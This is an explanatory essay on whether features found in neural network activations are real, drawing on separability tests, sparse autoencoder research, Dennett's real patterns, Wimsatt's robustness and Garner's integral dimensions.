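Verification may not require a unique set of variables. A programmer who wants to store a point on a map can declare one record with two fields, or two separate numbers. A compiler can turn both versions into identical machine code, so nobody could tell from that code which version the programmer wrote. Both programs are correct, and we can prove the same things about their behavior. Similarly, a verified description of a network needs variables that match the network's states, but other sets of variables might match them just as well.

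Chris Olah of Anthropic is less committed to any particular list. He doubts that his own definitions will last, and he recommends *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's book about how mathematicians revise definitions in response to counterexamples. But he also hopes that deeper ideas will "cut reality apart". That is a realist's hope, and it is compatible with his doubts, because there can be facts about a network's features that today's definitions miss.

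### The argument from the analyst's choices

A sceptic can argue against realism as follows:

1. For a fixed network, the verdict on a subspace can change with the texts, the inner product, the permitted transformations, the cut-off and the task.
2. What exists in the network stays the same whatever the analyst chooses.
3. If the verdict only reported what exists in the network, it could not change while the network stayed the same.
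4. Therefore, the verdict does not simply report what exists in the network.

The test results seem to depend on the analyst's choices, even when the network's weights stay the same. If summer and winter appear more often in the data, the square formed by the four seasons becomes inseparable. Using oblique axes nearly halves the separability index of the heptagon formed by the days of the week. In GPT-2-small, combining the same two scores differently moves the months far down the ranking.

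The conclusion follows, but it is weaker than it sounds. A train can move at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track and at zero relative to a passenger on board. The same argument would show that "the train is moving" does not simply report a fact about the train. That is correct, because the sentence is incomplete until we say what the train is moving relative to. Once we do, nobody gets to choose the speed. "Irreducible" is incomplete in the same way. Whether the completed claim is subjective depends on whether anything besides the analyst's preference can settle each choice:

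| Choice | What could settle it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Training data | Which stage of training to use, if there were several |
| Real or complex numbers | Weights | Nothing, because activations are real numbers |
| Inner product | Weights, in part | The last layer, and the queries and keys inside attention |
| Permitted transformations | Weights, in part | How complicated a curved transformation may be |
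| Task | Training data, in part | Which of the model's many abilities to examine |
| Width of the band in the mixture index | Weights, through experiments | How large a change in output matters |
| Cut-off for each score | Only the analyst | Everything |
| Formula for combining the scores | Only the analyst | Everything |

A network learns its weights from particular texts, so training could exploit only the correlations in those texts. Judging a subspace relative to the training data is therefore no more arbitrary than saying that lungs suit an animal to life in air, which refers to an environment that biologists did not choose. An analyst who tests a model on whatever texts are convenient does make a choice, and has to show that the result would be similar on the training data. This choice is hard to avoid in practice because developers often keep the training data secret.

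Mistral and Llama rescale each activation vector to a standard length, measured by the ordinary dot product, before a layer reads it. If we rotate the whole activation space and adjust the weights to match, the outputs stay the same. If we shear the space instead, the lengths change, which generally changes the outputs too. This is some reason to use the dot product for these vectors.

The way networks read their activations favours a separability test that allows every linear map, like the one in Theis's theorem, over one limited to rotations, like the definition that Engels and colleagues use. After rescaling the vector of activations, a layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights, so it can read two features that are 60 degrees apart as exactly as two that are perpendicular, provided nothing else interferes. But getting a radius and an angle from two coordinates requires neurons to do the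 calculation, which is a reason to allow curved transformations only if they are simple or the network demonstrably computes them.

Engels and colleagues set the width of the mixture index's band at a tenth of the average distance. An experiment could determine this width instead. We could move a weekday's activation vector by small amounts and measure how far it has to go before the model's answers change. Two points closer together than that would produce the same answers.

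We can't use a similar experiment to determine how many bits two coordinates must share before they count as one feature. With a cut-off of 0.95 bits, an evenly spaced ring of six values is separable and a ring of eight is not, because their scores are 0.92 and 1.00. With a cut-off of 0.90, neither is separable. Nothing about either ring justifies putting the cut-off between their scores, so the sceptic is right that this part of the verdict is arbitrary. It would be less arbitrary if the scores of a network's clusters fell into two groups with a wide gap between them.

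However, an arbitrary cut-off does not make every classification arbitrary. Some people are tall by any sensible standard, even though there is no exact height at which people become tall. Similarly, a Gaussian cloud scores zero for separability, so its classification does not depend on the exact cut-off. Analysts can also avoid the problem by publishing the scores without classifying the subspaces.

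### Real relative to what?

The train suggests a position between the realist's and the sceptic's: a feature is real relative to a stated class of transformations and uses. A complete claim would then have this form:

*On texts D, the subspace V at layer L of a network does not split under the transformations in class G, for the uses U, to within a tolerance t.*

Two analysts who make the same choices where a test leaves them open, and who have enough data, should reach the same result, but analysts who choose differently can reach different verdicts without contradicting each other. Yao, Li and Liu similarly ask researchers to state the inner product.

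The months show how this works. Suppose all twelve are equally common and lie at equal distances around a ring. No linear map splits them into independent parts. But a curved map can move the twelve points to a grid with four columns and three rows, where the column is the quarter of the year and the row is the month's place within the quarter. Every combination of column and row occurs equally often, so the two are independent. They account exactly for the information in the month:

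log₂ 12 = log₂ 4 + log₂ 3 = 2 + 1.58 = 3.58 bits

So the months are one feature relative to linear maps and two relative to curved maps. Seven equally likely weekdays don't split even under curved maps, because seven is prime and so seven points can't fill a grid with multiple rows and columns. It would be odd to conclude that the week is more unified than the year. Whether a model's months are really two features depends on whether the model uses them as two. A model that answers questions about company accounts might calculate the quarter, and interventions could test whether any layer uses the quarter separately from the month's position within it.

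One objection is that defining irreducibility relative to a class of transformations makes it too easy for a feature to count as real. Every subspace is irreducible relative to some class, since we could allow only the identity transformation. We therefore learn very little about a subspace from the fact that it is irreducible relative to some class.

The answer is to accept only classes of transformations that the network or its inputs justify. These could be the maps that the next layer can carry out, or operations such as moving forward by a day. Nothing in the network or its inputs justifies the class that contains only the do-nothing transformation. Several classes still remain under this restriction, so it doesn't produce the single list of variables that the realist hoped for. There are still facts about what splits under which transformation, and about what the network does with the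 pieces.

That loss matters less to a researcher who wants to steer a model's answers about months, and so needs only the facts about that task, than to one who wants a single circuit diagram of the whole model. The second researcher has to decide which nodes to draw, and the middle position does not give a unique answer.

### No canonical dictionary

The tests also depend on where the candidate subspaces come from. When SAEs first appeared to work well, some researchers hoped they would find canonical units, a complete and unique list of features that do not break down further. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued that they do not in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025).

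"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports two experiments. In one, the researchers moved dictionary elements from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these elements improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions because they captured information it had missed. Others could replace similar elements that it already had. In the other experiment, they trained an SAE on the dictionary elements of another SAE. An element for Albert Einstein broke down into elements for scientists, Germany and famous people. Making a dictionary larger therefore adds things that smaller ones missed, but it also adds compounds of simpler things, so there is no obvious size at which to stop.

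Curved shapes could explain part of this instability, since the dictionaries from two training runs may be what Bhalla and colleagues call "different but equally valid decompositions" of the same shape. If so, an analyst can treat the subspace as real and the directions inside it as a matter of convention. The bilinear autoencoders that Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues trained are consistent with this idea, since their overall subspaces matched much better than their individual latents.

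But this explanation doesn't cover Einstein, because scientists, Germany and famous people are not neighbouring positions on a curve. The choice there is between a compound and its parts, as with Bushnaq's elephants and their attributes. Finding a stable subspace would not settle that choice. Bhalla and colleagues describe their use of the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", and leave open whether real representations meet the mathematical definition.

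In 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned the search for a list of features more generally. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but he doubts that everything a network computes consists of operations on such directions, each with a simple meaning. He calls this stronger claim the strong feature hypothesis. Even a word like "dog" raises problems for the hypothesis, because it is unclear whether "dog" is simple or a compound of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler.

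Another of his examples is a model that represents coloured shapes by combining three colours with three shapes. Six directions are enough, but a large SAE might learn nine, one for each combination. The separability test handles this case well because, if colour and shape are independent in the texts, the space splits into a colour part and a shape part that share no information, however many directions the SAE has learned. The test does not solve the problem of "dog", because it does not determine how finely a concept should be divided into breeds.

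Smith's other objections apply to subspaces as much as to directions. A program may need a counter that records how many times it has repeated a step. The counter has a definite role but matches nothing in the input or output, so an analyst who looks only at which texts activate it may never understand it. Smith concludes that a feature's meaning lies in how the network uses it, which may differ between contexts. This supports including the network's use of a feature in any claim about it.

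Smith also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system can know something tacitly, without storing it as a separate item. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may rate one move above another because of a long search through possible continuations. The rating is easy to find, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model, so the example shows only that tacit knowledge is possible. If it is common, a complete list of irreducible subspaces would still leave out much of what a network can do.

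### Patterns that compress and predict

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives an account of what makes something like a belief real, and the account applies to features too. Dennett starts with a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form five black bars. Random errors then change some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but if there are only a few errors, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". On this view, observers differ in which patterns they notice, but they don't create them.

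By this standard, both descriptions of an ideal weekday ring, as a plane and as seven directions, are real patterns, although compression can still rank them. In GPT-2-small, the plane takes fewer bits than the raw activation vectors once there are at least three inputs, and the seven directions do once there are at least eight.

The standard does rule out a trivial kind of dictionary. Giving each of Dennett's pictures a name would not compress them, because the system would need a name for every possible picture, and the longest names would take as many bits as the pictures themselves. An SAE with a separate element for every input would compress nothing for the same reason.

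Dennett then asks what happens when two descriptions conflict. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations of a person's mind to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which measure the same temperatures with different numbers. Dennett prefers to compare them to two gamblers. Jones bets on the simple bars and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in the errors, so he bets on a more complicated pattern and is wrong less often. They sometimes make opposite bets, and they disagree about which dots are noise, but both get rich. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has the right pattern.

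Each comparison fits some of the choices in the tests. Rotating the axes inside the weekday plane is like changing from Fahrenheit to Celsius, because it leaves every prediction unchanged. Choosing between a ring and seven isolated points is more like the disagreement between Jones and Brown. For "very late on Monday", an analyst who recognises only seven points predicts Monday's point and treats any deviation as noise, while an analyst who uses a continuous ring predicts a position between Monday and Tuesday. If such phrases are rare, the first analyst will predict almost as well as the second, with a simpler rule.

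But Dennett's stalemate requires that neither side could improve its theory by studying the bets it loses. That isn't true of the month questions that Feucht and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, because all the model's errors came when the sum ran into the next year. Someone who bet on rotation would lose only on those questions, and base-ten addition followed by a conversion would explain why. Experiments can therefore settle some disputes that compression leaves open.

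Another reason not to rely on compression alone is that the simplest description of a pattern can leave out how it arose. Dennett argues that it can be rational to use such a description even if we have good evidence that a different process produced the pattern. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the next dot, but researchers who study networks usually want to know the process. In the experiments of Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, word statistics produced one ring and modular addition produced another, and a short description of the shape would not include this difference.

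The philosopher of science James McAllister argues that data contain many patterns, so we need some way to tell which ones are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. Describing the data more briefly than a raw list does is an easy test to pass, and a subspace could pass it because of how the texts were sampled.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, argues that we can understand human learning as the extraction of real patterns from sensory data. Training a language model also extracts patterns, but from text. We could therefore adopt a stricter test that requires a feature to be a pattern that training extracted and that later layers use, as well as one that an analyst can find in the activations. On present evidence, the ring of months in GPT-2-small meets only part of this requirement. The model learned the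 ring, but it can't do the calendar arithmetic that would show the ring in use.

### Agreement between independent methods

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of science, puts less weight on how well one description works and more on whether different methods lead to the same thing. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, sets out a procedure with four steps:

1. Use several independent methods of detecting, measuring or deriving something.
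2. Look for what stays the same in their results.
3. Find out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on.
4. Explain any cases in which the methods disagree.

Whatever stays the same is robust. *Mathematical Robustness* (Corfield, 2008) quotes Wimsatt's later definition, that things are robust if they are accessible "in a variety of independent ways", and gives the example of Jupiter's moons. The moons' robustness was in dispute when Galileo invited other astronomers to look through his telescope. *Robustness and reality* (Eronen, 2015) argues that we are justified in believing that something is real insofar as we have robust evidence for it.

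Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. If three methods each have a 20 per cent chance of error and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If all three rest on the same mistaken assumption, that chance can be as high as 20 per cent. Wimsatt calls this second kind of agreement "illusory robustness".

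Visual inspection and the indices both respond to the shape of the weekday ring, so their agreement adds little evidence. The interventions are a better check because they depend on the model's answers. The searches also found similar planes in two models. The plane is therefore fairly robust.

The claim that the plane holds a single feature is much less robust. It rests mainly on the statistical indices, because the interventions never compared the plane with a line inside it. Engels and colleagues call the plane from their SAE more "robust" than the one they fitted to the task, meaning that it still worked two layers away. This kind of robustness is narrower than Wimsatt's, since it only requires neighbouring layers to agree under one method.

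When tests disagree, Dennett allows that the conflicting patterns may both be real, so an analyst may at some point stop trying to choose between them. Wimsatt's fourth step instead requires the analyst to explain the disagreement, and the explanation sometimes shows which test to trust.

For example, the independence test would treat Llama 3.1 8B's number circles with periods 10 and 100 as a single feature, although separate groups of neurons compute them. The dependence between the circles comes from the numbers themselves, so it would appear in any network that represents both. The neurons are better evidence of how this network adds.

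The statistical and group tests also give different results for the square of four seasons, but neither result is wrong, because independence and behaviour under rotation are different properties. Combining the results into one verdict would wrongly suggest that they conflict.

### Integral and separable dimensions

For more than fifty years, psychologists studying perception have faced a similar problem in deciding whether people process two dimensions of an object, such as its brightness and shape, as a unit or separately. Wendell Garner called dimensions integral if people process them as a unit and separable if they don't. He defined both kinds by what he called converging operations, several tests that were supposed to agree. This is close to Wimsatt's idea of robustness.

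In the best-known tests, people sort objects by one dimension as fast as they can, under three conditions:

| Condition | What happens to the other dimension | Result if the dimensions are integral |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | It stays the same | |
| Correlated | It changes together with the relevant dimension | Sorting is faster |
| Orthogonal | It changes independently | Sorting is slower |

If the dimensions are separable, people can ignore the irrelevant one, so their speed should be about the same throughout. *Garner interference is not solely driven by stimulus uncertainty* (Burns, 2016) gives colour and shape as an example of separable dimensions, and hue and brightness as an example of integral ones.

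Garner and Felfoldy used this design in 1970 with colour chips that varied in brightness and saturation. People sorted the chips faster when the two varied together and slower when they varied independently, so the dimensions counted as integral. But if one chip shows the brightness and a separate chip shows the saturation, the two no longer affect each other. So whether two dimensions are integral depends on how they are presented, just as irreducibility depends on the layer and the texts.

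Later researchers questioned what the tests measure. In *Classifying integral stimuli*, Lockhead and King (1977) found that the distance between objects in a space of perceived similarity predicted how fast people classified them, and argued that common definitions of integrality confound it with similarity. For example, two color chips that differ by one unit of brightness are one unit apart. If they also differ by one unit of saturation, they are √2, or about 1.41, units apart, assuming Euclidean distance. People might sort chips that differ in both ways faster just because they look more different.

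Burns's stronger objection, in *The Many Faces of Garner Interference*, is that models in which the dimensions do not interact can also produce the results that supposedly show integrality. In a simple race between two independent detectors, for example, one responds to brightness and the other to saturation. Each takes between 400 and 600 milliseconds, with every time in that range equally likely. One detector alone takes 500 milliseconds on average. If either can give the answer, the faster of the two takes about 467 on average, so the person responds about 33 milliseconds faster even though the detectors do not interact.

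The tests can also disagree with one another. Algom, Dekel and Pansky (1996) showed people numerals that varied in value and printed size. When value and size were about equally easy to judge, they looked separable if they varied independently but affected each other if they varied together. The pattern changed when one was easier to judge than the other. A researcher who used only one condition, or did not match the difficulty, could have concluded either that the dimensions were separable or that they interacted.

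Psychologists could keep the distinction despite such results. According to Burns, Garner's tasks became the dominant way to study how perceptual dimensions interact. But a finding of integrality now needs controls for similarity and for independent detectors. A finding of irreducibility similarly needs controls for the choice of texts and for single lines within the plane.

Researchers also learned to ask separately whether two dimensions are integral and whether they are privileged axes for the listener. *The Distinction Between Integral And Separable Dimensions* examines both questions for pitch and loudness. Its first experiment adjusted the sounds so that changing one dimension would not alter how people perceived the other. Pitch and loudness then behaved as integral dimensions in the sorting task. This result does not show whether listeners could describe the same sounds equally well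 using two other axes. Similarly, evidence that the coordinates of the weekday plane belong together would not show that every pair of axes is equally good, since the network might still use one axis to tell weekends from working days.
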